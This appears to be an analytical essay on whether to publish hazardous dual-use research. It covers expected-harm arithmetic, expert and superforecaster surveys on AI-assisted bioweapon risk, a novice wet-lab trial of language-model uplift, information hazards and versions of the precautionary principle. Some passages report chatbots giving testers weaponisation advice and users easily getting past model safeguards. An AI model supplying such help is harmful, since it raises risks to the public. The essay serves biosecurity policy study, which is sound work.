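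We can apply the same calculation to Fouchier's letter. His figure amounts to at most 3 in 100 billion per laboratory per year. Suppose we are 99% confident in his reasoning, and that if he is wrong the risk is 0.01%, the lowest figure consistent with Lipsitch and Inglesby's numbers. The overall risk is then about one in a million, more than 30,000 times his estimate. That risk may still be acceptable, but the estimate depends almost entirely on how much we trust his argument rather than on his arithmetic.

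If a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, the true risk could be far higher but only slightly lower. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, which is correct for moderate probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist put the chance that a particle collider would create a dangerous black hole below one in 10 to the power of 40, and argues that this estimate is much more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

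This reasoning can be abused, since anyone can imagine an unknown flaw in a reassuring argument. The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is also a guess, and a critic who sets it at one half can make almost any experiment look unacceptable. Ord and colleagues recommended looking for a second, independent argument, because the chance that both are wrong is smaller than the chance that either one is. They also split an argument into its background theory, its model of the situation and its calculations, so that a reviewer can check each for errors. Fouchier's arithmetic is fine, but his model's assumption of independent safeguards and the numbers he put into it are doubtful.

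The chance that an estimate is wrong matters much less when the estimate is moderate. If a report puts the risk at 0.3%, and there is a 1% chance that the report is wrong and the risk is actually 1%, the combined risk is 0.307%. Most published estimates of biological misuse are about this size, and the main uncertainty about them is more ordinary.

### Asking experts

When there are few records and every model depends on guesses, researchers can collect the guesses systematically by asking many people for a probability on the same precise question and reporting the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the largest such study on AI and biological weapons, from 2025. Its participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. More than three quarters of the experts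 had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

Participants in the study estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. Participants then considered several abilities that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might gain. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that a model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

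The experts expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their leading models proprietary and protected them against attempts to get around their restrictions, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts were wrong by at least five years about something much easier to measure than terrorists' intentions.

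Taken at face value, the conditional forecast implied that the median should have risen to about 1.5% once the condition was met. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median was again 0.3% when the Institute surveyed a second panel after August 2025. The comparison is rough, because the panels had different members and the second question also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Still, it suggests either that people are better at saying a capability would be alarming than at raising their estimates when it arrives, or that the test mattered less than the first panel had thought.

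The second panel's 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists disagreed widely, which the median alone does not show. A quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200. Both panels' questions covered accidental as well as deliberate releases, so even the median is not strictly a probability of misuse.

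The second panel also predicted the outcome of a laboratory trial of AI help for novices. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete the main tasks, but only 5% did. Experts had thus expected AI to take longer to pass a virology test than it did, and to help novices more in the lab than it did. Virologists made the worst predictions about the trial and superforecasters the best, but the groups were small and the difference may be due to chance.

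In an earlier tournament run by the Institute, superforecasters generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than the specialists. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the two groups' estimates were closest for natural disease, at 1% and 0.85%. Natural disease is also the category with the most historical cases.

After the panel learned the trial's results, 65 of its members answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers also narrowed considerably. Some of this was presumably a response to better evidence, but the forecasters had also seen one another's estimates, and people may move towards a group's answer without knowing whether it is right.

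Events will not soon show which estimates are right. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, that will be consistent with both a forecast of 0.005% and one of 1%. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, a forecast that neither outcome could have shown to be wrong. Forecasters can build a reputation for accuracy on questions that are resolved often, such as elections, but nobody knows how well that accuracy carries over to events that may never happen.

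The disagreement is large enough to reverse an editor's decision. Suppose withholding a paper would remove one-hundredth of the total risk of a human-caused epidemic over ten years, and the annual risk stays at its 2028 level. Withholding would then lower the ten-year risk by about 5 in a million for a forecaster who puts the annual risk at 0.005%, and by about 1 in 1,000 for one who puts it at 1%. The break-even probability in the earlier example was 1 in 10,000, so the first forecaster would publish and the second would not. Both calculations depend on the one-hundredth reduction, which no participant in either survey was asked to estimate.

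## How much difference withholding makes

That one-hundredth was an invented figure, and for most papers nobody has a better one. The true figure depends on the number of attempts, how long the restriction works, and how much the information improves an attacker's chance of success. If attackers could get the information elsewhere, or could not use it, that improvement is close to zero, and withholding the paper achieves almost nothing, however many people the epidemic would kill.

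### What attackers would have anyway

Even if the discoverer of hazardous knowledge doesn't publish it, attackers might discover it themselves, learn it from other attackers, or read it in someone else's paper (Shevlane and Dafoe, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, 2020).

AI companies often argue that dangerous information is already public. In April 2026, biosecurity experts who test chatbots for these companies told the New York Times that several widely available chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

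The first part of that reply may be true of every sentence in the answers, but a novice with only a library still has to find the useful papers among thousands, recognise which ones are wrong, and put the steps in order. A source that does this for him can raise his chance of success without telling him anything secret. It can also answer questions he would not have known to look up. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said of one chatbot, "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it."

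*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a dangerous project to a puzzle. Each piece is less hazardous when many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. An editor therefore cannot judge a manuscript's danger without knowing what others have already published.

How much difference withholding makes also depends on who the attackers are. If they are few and highly skilled, Lewis and colleagues would share findings that are easy to rediscover, since the attackers probably have them already and defenders may not. But if they are many and unskilled, most of them may never make even an easy discovery on their own.

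Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. In the epidemic example, the well-equipped group was in this zone, and the amateurs were below it. A state laboratory that would succeed six times in ten with or without the paper would be above it. Withholding the paper would not change the state's chance of success, even though the state is the most likely to succeed.

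Different parts of one publication can help different people. In AI research, a new scientific insight is most useful to experts who had nearly reached it. Working code helps people who could not have written it, and a trained model helps those who could not afford to train one. A researcher worried mainly about misuse by amateurs could therefore publish the insight and withhold the code, although others might later use the paper to write simpler tools that amateurs could use.

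### When somebody else will publish it

Scientists sometimes say that withholding a result is pointless because a rival group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose ten laboratories can each make the same discovery. Each can truthfully say that its own silence would change nothing, because the other nine will publish. If they all reason this way, they will all publish, even though together they could have kept the discovery secret.

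Still, it is odd to ignore what a restriction would achieve. If a rival's paper will appear next week whatever you do, withholding yours delays the information by only a week. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule makes more sense when the laboratories can still reach an agreement, or when one laboratory's restraint makes others more likely to follow. The physicists of 1939 were in this position until Joliot refused to join them.

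Comparisons between AI models raise the same problem. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus. Some used the company's new Beam model, and others used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Those who used Beam scored lower on a checklist of 14 things that a workable plan should contain. This is fair evidence that Beam adds little to what people could already do.

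But an industry that only compared each new model with what was already available could raise the risk a great deal. If five successive models each add one percentage point to a novice's chance of success, that chance rises by five points, even though no company added more than one.

### What publication can add

According to Lewis and colleagues, publicity had encouraged biological attacks long before al-Zawahiri's message. When governments publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan learned that Western powers considered such weapons useful, which encouraged it to develop them and use them in the Second World War. A late attempt to suppress a paper can have a similar effect, because attackers learn from the public row which approach experts fear most.

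A result can also help an attacker by showing that a method works. An attacker who has thought of five methods but has enough money to try only one gains a lot by learning which of them succeeded in a laboratory.

Lewis and colleagues consider information especially hazardous when it can replace something that attackers lack. If a group has money and trained staff but cannot obtain a virus, a way to build one might help it, but a better way to grow one would not. The hazard can also change after publication. A method that is harmless now because it needs an expensive machine may be dangerous in ten years, when the machine is cheap.

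### When publication helps defenders more

Defenders also read papers, so Shevlane and Dafoe ask of both defenders and attackers whether they would have the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. They add that publication protects people only if a good defence is possible, enough people work on it, and it can spread at a reasonable price.

There is usually a reasonable case for publishing software flaws, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a fix. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet, and attackers might well have found the flaw on their own.

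A weakness in physical locks is much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher from computer security, where publishing flaws is normal, explained how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the shape of its master key. He wrote that there was no simple, completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Building managers across the world would have had to change their locks by hand, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

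Publishing information about nuclear weapons helps defenders even less. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a design for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker. City planners need to know roughly how large an explosion would be, but not how to cause it.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI research was often closer to locks than to software, because the weaknesses it exposes can be hard to fix. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update can't change that. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would do more to help misuse than to prevent it in "a significant fraction of cases". They counted only effects on security, so the other benefits of the research might still justify publication in those cases.

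### Mousepox and horsepox

Lewis and colleagues recommend trying to foresee hazardous results before starting the work, asking how much the information would help people with good and bad intentions, and then disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages those with bad intentions. The 2001 mousepox paper shows how hard it can be to judge how much the information would help each group.

Australian researchers were looking for a way to control mouse populations when they made a vaccine-resistant virus that raised fears about smallpox. The Australian government judged it safer to publish the work, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Some experts welcomed the paper because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough, and it prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Others thought it only put people in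 danger.

Two scientists at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that the experiment should not have been done. If the result was predictable, the paper was less useful both to skilled attackers and to the defenders it was supposed to warn. Less skilled attackers might still have gained something, since a successful experiment is much more convincing than a specialist's prediction.

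Lewis and colleagues thought the paper supplied a large part of the knowledge needed to cause a catastrophe that could threaten civilisation, and that disclosing it might therefore require stronger reasons. However, smallpox no longer circulates, so an attacker in 2001 could not have collected it from a patient. The few governments that might have had access to the virus presumably also had virologists who could have thought of the experiment. Probably almost no one in 2001 was in the Goldilocks zone, able to use the paper's findings but unable to come up with them independently.

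The mousepox result published in 2001 may have become more hazardous 17 years later, in a way an editor at the time could hardly have allowed for. In January 2018 a journal published a paper on making horsepox, another relative of smallpox, from scratch in the laboratory. Lewis and colleagues mention it as perhaps the most recent sign that the existing system sometimes fails. The main worry was less horsepox itself than the paper's suggestion that someone who could not obtain a related virus might be able to build it. Information of this kind can replace a missing material.

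The two papers also differ in how well partial disclosure would have worked. Health officials needed to know that someone could build a poxvirus, but not how. They would have learned this from a private briefing or a short announcement, and vetted specialists could have requested the method. With mousepox, the warning officials needed was close to the idea an attacker would want, so removing the methods from the paper would have protected less.

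Lewis and colleagues suggest other compromises, such as checking who has access to a result, or not pointing out how someone could misuse it. They admit that these measures may not last as scientific literature becomes easier to find and understand. Chatbots that can explain technical papers to novices presumably make obscure wording a weaker protection than it was in 2018.

### Hands-on skill

Much of what a laboratory worker knows is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down or to teach except by practice. Lewis and colleagues, citing Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, suggest that the absence of this knowledge from scientific papers may be an important barrier to misuse. They also note that past weapons programmes struggled to distribute even very lethal toxins. If attackers are held back mainly by a lack of skill, withholding a paper that doesn't teach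 it makes little difference.

The microbiologist Michael Imperiale similarly says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that producing a deadly virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The article adds that an experimenter has to work out why one delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next, which nobody learns from a textbook alone.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They work at SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI systems for biological risks. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022,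 so basic laboratory skill cannot be very rare.

Their argument depends on the claim that the simplest route to a biological weapon needs only basic skills. If an attacker is bound to run into failures that no manual describes, the years of experience still matter. The graduates are also weaker evidence than they seem, because nearly all of them had teachers, and a lone attacker may not have one.

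### A laboratory trial with novices

The trial that surprised the forecasters took place in the summer of 2025 and tested how far novices could get without a teacher, and whether AI helped. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran with the companies' safety filters off, so the filters cannot explain the results.

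The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and let them choose materials from a list that included useless ones. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

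Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) and five in the group without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The difference was far from statistically significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have given that group the higher completion rate.

AI may have helped with individual tasks. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant. The AI group also got further through almost every stage of the work, but did not finish more often.

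After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues built a statistical model that combined all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. We cannot get the effect on the core sequence by multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task in it, because people who do well at one task tend to do well at others. The model's estimate for the sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

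The counterfactual impact depends on the starting rate as well as the ratio. If we start from the internet group's 6.6%, multiplying by 1.32 gives about 8.7%, an increase of roughly two percentage points. At the ends of the interval, AI would lower the rate by two points or raise it by nine. For a group that starts at one in 10,000, multiplying by 1.32 adds about three in 100,000.

The trial was too small to find a moderate effect reliably. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The result is fairly good evidence against a very large effect for these people using these models, but weak evidence that there was no effect.

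The study also leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. The participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the tasks separately rather than as one project. A real attacker might fail at any of these stages, but he might also have more than eight weeks, and more practice with AI than the four hours of training the participants received.

The results partly support both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult. Yet very few finished the sequence in up to 156 hours in the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to copy from a video than from a description. If so, withholding text would do little to stop people from learning those skills.

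### Newer models and more skilled users

The participants' records suggest that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined how the AI group assembled its DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them (about 21%) made the right product. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the practical stage could be as high as 41%.

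That figure may be too high for novices in general, since those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Most of the 29 still failed. But choosing the pieces was a computer task, and the AI models had often given wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded requests better. They expect that future trials could find a larger effect, though they did not run a new trial.

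AI already makes a large difference to biology work done on a computer. Early studies of written plans found that AI offered little or no benefit over the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so AI could help people more as they learn to use it or hand it more of the work.

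Skilled users may gain more. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can recognise a wrong answer, ask a precise question, and fit good advice into work she already understands. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with its Claude Mythos Preview model than with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully workable. The result does not show whether anyone could carry out the plans.

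Writing for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, a co-author of the 2025 trial called on researchers to start piloting trials with experts. Such trials are harder to run because experts are more difficult to recruit, success at new research is harder to define, and the research itself may be hazardous. Reflection said in November 2026 that its own laboratory trials were at an early stage.

A much larger effect on novices would not raise the total risk in proportion. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future trial found fivefold uplift. One interpretation is that novices account for a quarter of the present risk, since multiplying that quarter by five and leaving the rest unchanged would double the total. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, for instance by assuming that a model that helped novices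 that much would also help experts.

### How long a restriction lasts

An AI model's refusal to answer protects people only until an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Open-weight models matter because users can alter them to remove refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If open-weight models reach a given ability six months after the best closed ones, refusals by the closed models can delay public access to that ability by at most six months. The lag of open-weight models on general tests is only a rough guide to this delay, because a developer might leave dangerous biology out of a model's training, or an outsider might train it back in.

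Refusals can also fail sooner. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards. A six-month lead provides much less than six months of protection if most determined users can get around the restriction on the first day.

A six-month delay covers only one twentieth of a ten-year period, but it can still be worthwhile because it withholds the benefits for less time than a permanent ban. In the epidemic example, with 0.02 expected attempts in ten years, publication would add about 40 expected deaths a year, and the treatment would save ten lives a year. Holding the paper back for six months would prevent 20 expected deaths and lose five lives, because patients would still get the treatment afterwards.

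Whether those 20 deaths are prevented or only postponed depends on the defenders. Suppose that once they learn of the discovery, they need six months to prepare a countermeasure that prevents three quarters of the added deaths. The editor can publish at once, keep the paper from everyone for six months, or show it only to the defenders during that time. After the first year, expected deaths are the same in all three cases. In the first year, they are as follows:

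| | Publish at once | Tell nobody for six months | Tell only the defenders for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Added deaths in the first six months** | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Added deaths in the next six months** | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| **Lives lost because the treatment is late** | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | 25 | 25 | 10 |

Keeping the paper from everyone does no better than publishing it, because it only postpones the six months without a countermeasure. Telling the defenders first saves 15 lives compared with either alternative. Computer security researchers do roughly the same when they tell a software's maker about a flaw before telling the public. Telling the defenders first would fail if one of them leaked the paper, and it would help little if no countermeasure could be ready before publication.

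AI companies can correct more later if they release a model in closed form before releasing it in a form that anyone can keep. A METR author argues that if a trial shows a closed model is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards, which it can't do once people have their own copies. The company might therefore accept a somewhat higher risk for a few months while the model is closed, provided that misuse is unlikely.

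He also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, since recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. Trials are also slow. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, and AI companies launched four new leading models while it was running. If a company waits for such a trial before starting on safeguards, open-weight models may catch up before the safeguards are ready.

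## Precaution when the probabilities cannot be settled

An AI company that waits for a laboratory trial may act too late, and an editor whose advisers' estimates differ by a factor of 200 could wait indefinitely for them to agree. Both have to decide while the probabilities are still disputed. The best-known advice for doing so is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has shown that a serious harm is likely. The principle began in Sweden and West Germany in the late 1960s and spread through environmental law. Ethicists have since proposed applying it to dual-use research.

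### Versions of the principle

The precautionary principle has at least twenty versions, which have little in common. In *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, the philosopher Steve Clarke groups them by how they relate to cost-benefit analysis, of which the expected-harm test is an example.

Some versions of the precautionary principle only correct bad habits in how people weigh costs and benefits. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This rule was a response to officials who had been counting only proven harms.

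Other versions shift the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a 1998 meeting where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread Statement. They wanted precautions even when nobody had fully established cause and effect, and they wanted whoever proposes an activity to have to prove it is safe.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle do not weigh an activity's benefits against its risks. Under a declaration from a 1994 conference on Europe's seas, for example, "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety is sufficient to stop it if the worst case is serious enough.

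An editor would handle a worrying manuscript very differently under each version. Under the Rio wording, she may not dismiss the danger merely because nobody has proved that anyone would misuse the paper. Under Wingspread, the authors must convince her that publication is safe. Under the declaration on the seas, she must reject the paper if someone describes how it could lead to an epidemic and she cannot completely rule that out.

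*A Precautionary Principle for Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (Kuhlau, Höglund and colleagues, 2011) would oblige the scientific community to develop and follow precautions where there is serious and credible concern that legitimate research threatens human health and security. David Resnik's version of the principle similarly calls for reasonable measures against serious and plausible harms. A harm is plausible in his sense if it fits what scientists already know, even if nobody can give its probability.

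Both versions exclude merely imagined dangers, but they rely on a few adjectives to settle the hard part of the editor's decision. Suppose one adviser puts the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.005% and another puts it at 1%. Both are serious people with credible concerns, so the editor ought to do something, but she still doesn't know whether to reject the paper, cut a table or telephone the health ministry. Clarke complains that some precautionary principles, including the version by Kuhlau and colleagues, are so vague that they express little more than enthusiasm for precaution.

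Clarke's analysis also implies that a separate precautionary principle adds little to cost-benefit analysis. Cost-benefit analysis does not require full certainty about a harm before counting it, or put the burden of proof on critics. Those were mistakes people made in applying it. An analyst who multiplies an uncertain harm by its probability has already done what the Rio Declaration requires. The strong versions of the principle depart from cost-benefit analysis by ignoring benefits.

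Defenders of the principle reply that an analyst cannot multiply by an unknown probability. They rely on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where reliable evidence supports a probability, and uncertainty, where it does not. A coin flip is pure risk, and Clarke's example of pure uncertainty is what the afterlife might be like. Clarke answers that most decisions involve both. An insurer knows a good deal about house fires but must guess at some other dangers, and still has to set a price. The misuse of research also involves both, since there is some evidence about laboratory skill and almost none about how many people want to start an epidemic.

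Clarke seems right about the logic, but the mild versions may still be useful reminders. An editor who publishes because "there is no evidence that anyone would misuse this" makes the mistake the Rio Declaration was meant to correct.

Selgelid took a different approach when the US National Institutes of Health commissioned him to analyse the ethics of gain-of-function research. He proposed eight considerations, including how important the research question is, whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and whether a safer study would do as well. A study can do better or worse on each, and failing on one does not rule it out. The greater a study's expected benefits, the more willing he was to accept risks that might prove unmanageable, whereas a strong precautionary principle would never allow such risks. He also thought that policy should reflect the public's attitude to risk. How cautious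 to be is then partly a question of values, and virologists have no special authority on that question.

### Why strong precaution forbids every option

Sunstein (2003) argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. This objection is more damaging than the usual one, which is that the principle stops too much.

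Clarke illustrates the problem with a country that is short of energy. Strong precaution forbids building nuclear power stations, because they might have accidents, and burning more fossil fuel, because that would worsen climate change. It also forbids persuading people to use less energy, because that might cause social unrest. If these are the only options, the government is not allowed to choose any of them.

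An editor with a paper on a dangerous virus is in the same position, because each of her options has a terrible worst case that she can't rule out. If she publishes the paper, an attacker might use it. If she rejects it, vaccine developers might miss something they need before a natural pandemic. If she sends it only to vetted laboratories, either disaster could still happen, since one laboratory might leak it and another that needs it might be left out.

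People who apply strong precaution rarely notice that withholding information can also cause harm. Sunstein, in *Precautions & nature*, argues that the principle gives guidance only to those who look at a narrow part of what is at stake. Clarke adds that most versions make this narrow view easy to take, because people apply them to one option at a time. A review form might include a question about whether someone could misuse a result, but none about who would suffer if nobody read it.

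The availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples, makes the problem worse. Most American biologists can recall the anthrax letters of 2001, but nobody can recall a treatment that was never invented because a paper went unpublished, so harm from withholding research can seem less likely than it is.

One way to avoid the contradiction is to ignore any risk below a certain level of probability or severity. Clarke calls this a "Goldilocks strategy". A threshold set too high excludes the dangers that the principle's supporters care about, while one set too low forbids every option again. Setting it correctly requires the knowledge that is missing. In the earlier example, withholding a paper removed one-hundredth of the epidemic risk, which was a reduction of between 5 in a million and 1 in 1,000 over ten years, depending on the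 forecast. Any threshold between those figures would be met on some forecasts and not on others.

### Catastrophic harm

Sunstein did not reject precaution altogether. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein supported special precautions against worst cases that are truly catastrophic, and gave three reasons:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is.
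- Politicians put off precautions whose costs come at once and whose benefits come much later.
- Some catastrophes have no known probability.

The first reason is an argument for doing the expected-harm calculation properly, not an objection to it. The second doesn't fit secrecy well. Precautions against climate change cost money now and help people later, so politicians are tempted to do too little. An editor who rejects a paper loses almost nothing today, while the patients it might have helped are years away and will never know. If she also gives too little weight to the future, she may well restrict too much.

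The third reason leads towards maximin, a rule by which a decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin needs no probabilities, but *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* identifies serious problems with it when avoiding the worst case would be very costly, would give up a large benefit or a possible "miracle", or would create uncertain risks of its own.

A precautionary principle limited to catastrophes helps most when only one option could lead to a catastrophe. Publishing a working design for a nuclear weapon comes close to such a case, since it is hard to think of a disaster that publication would prevent. Research on pandemic viruses is different because pandemics also arise naturally and the researchers say they are trying to prevent one, so withholding their work might also lead to a catastrophe.

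### Irreversible harm

Because publication cannot be undone, withholding information for now keeps both choices open. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) makes this kind of argument more precise. It argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later, when they may know more, much as an investor buys an option.

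The drawback of this option is the harm caused by delay. Suppose that releasing a paper would save 100 lives over ten years, and the editor thinks it equally likely that the expected deaths from misuse are 20 or 120. If she publishes now, she expects 100 lives saved and 70 deaths, a net gain of 30 lives.

Suppose she could find out which figure is right with a three-month study. If it is 20, she publishes and gains 78 lives over the remaining nine and three quarter years. If it is 120, she withholds the paper and gains nothing. Her average gain from waiting is 39 lives, nine more than from publishing at once.

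If the study took three years, the average gain would fall to 28 lives, slightly less than she would get by publishing immediately. With these figures, waiting for an answer is worthwhile for up to two and a half years. If she would learn nothing from the study, any delay would reduce the gain, though three months would reduce it by less than one life.

The argument therefore supports short delays while somebody studies the question, but it supports indefinite secrecy much more weakly. Irreversibility alone does not favour the editor's caution, because a patient's death during the delay is also irreversible. Her caution is favoured because she can change her mind later, but that ability is worth little if nobody is studying the question and no date has been set for reconsidering the paper.

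### Whether free speech requires the opposite

Free speech law usually treats doubt in the opposite way. Schauer (2009) observes in *Is It Better to Be Safe than Sorry?* that most disputes about free speech involve a claim that some speech causes harm, and that sometimes the causal claim is itself the main problem. His examples include cigarette advertisements and published bomb-making instructions. Saying that the instructions cause bombings usually means only that they make bombings more likely.

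Regulators have similar doubts about chemicals, and under a precautionary principle they may restrict a chemical before resolving those doubts. The title of Schauer's article raises the question of whether speech should be treated the same way, or whether a commitment to free speech means accepting the risk of harm.

Collins (2018) argues in *And Yet It Moves* that the First Amendment is meaningless unless it allows "some degree of real risk", and that those who want to restrict speech should have to show a degree of certainty about the harm. One of his examples is the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War that newspapers began to publish in 1971. The government told the Supreme Court that publication would endanger national security, but this claim proved to be exaggerated. Collins thinks suppression is especially likely when censors are sure of their cause but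 unsure how large the threat is, as they often are. He makes an exception for harm that is real, substantial and imminent.

The strongest reason for this attitude is distrust of the people who would do the censoring. One could call it a precautionary principle, with an abusive government as the worst case. Someone who would forbid all bans on hazardous papers because a tyrant might use them is concentrating on one disaster and ignoring another, as is someone who would ban a paper because a terrorist might use it. Sunstein's objection applies equally to both.

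The other usual argument against censorship, that critics can answer bad speech with more speech, does not cover accurate instructions. The argument from distrust of government still applies, and the Pentagon Papers are a fair reason to be suspicious when a government claims that a publication is too dangerous to print. But they are a poor guide to a virus that any competent laboratory could test. These arguments concern government censorship, so they do not bind a private editor.

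### Four rules applied to the same estimates

Suppose again that releasing a paper would save 100 lives. This time the advisers' estimates of expected deaths from release range from 20 to 120, and no study will settle which estimate is right. The editor could apply any of four rules that seem reasonable, with the following results.

| Rule | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Use the midpoint** | 70 deaths against 100 lives saved | Release |
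| **Use the highest estimate** | 120 deaths against 100 lives saved | Restrict |
| **Minimise the largest possible mistake** | Releasing wrongly loses 20 lives; restricting wrongly loses 80 | Release |
| **Act only if all estimates agree** | 20 is below 100, and 120 is above it | None |

The midpoint is the right figure if the editor thinks the top and bottom of the range are equally likely, but not if she has reason to trust one adviser more. If she thinks the true figure is either 20 or 120, she would have to be more than 80% confident in the higher one to expect restriction to save lives on average.

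Using the highest estimate gives the most worried adviser a great deal of power. If he lowered his figure from 120 to 95, the verdict would change, even if everybody else's opinion stayed the same. The rule also favours restriction here only because the benefit is assumed to be known. If the paper might save anywhere from 60 to 140 lives, the worst result of restricting it would be 140 deaths, compared with 120 from releasing it, so the same rule would favour release.

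The "worst case" in this example is the highest estimate of expected deaths. It differs from the worst outcome, an epidemic that kills a million people, which is possible under every estimate in the range. An editor who considered only the worst outcome would restrict the paper whether the advisers said 20 or 120.

The agreement rule is attractive because the editor never has to choose between experts. If all the estimates were between 20 and 90, she would publish, and every other rule in the table would give the same result. But when estimates differ by a factor of 200, they will often fall on both sides of the benefit. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof, which she could have decided before reading the paper. She restricts it if its authors must show that release is safe, and publishes it if its critics must show that release is dangerous.

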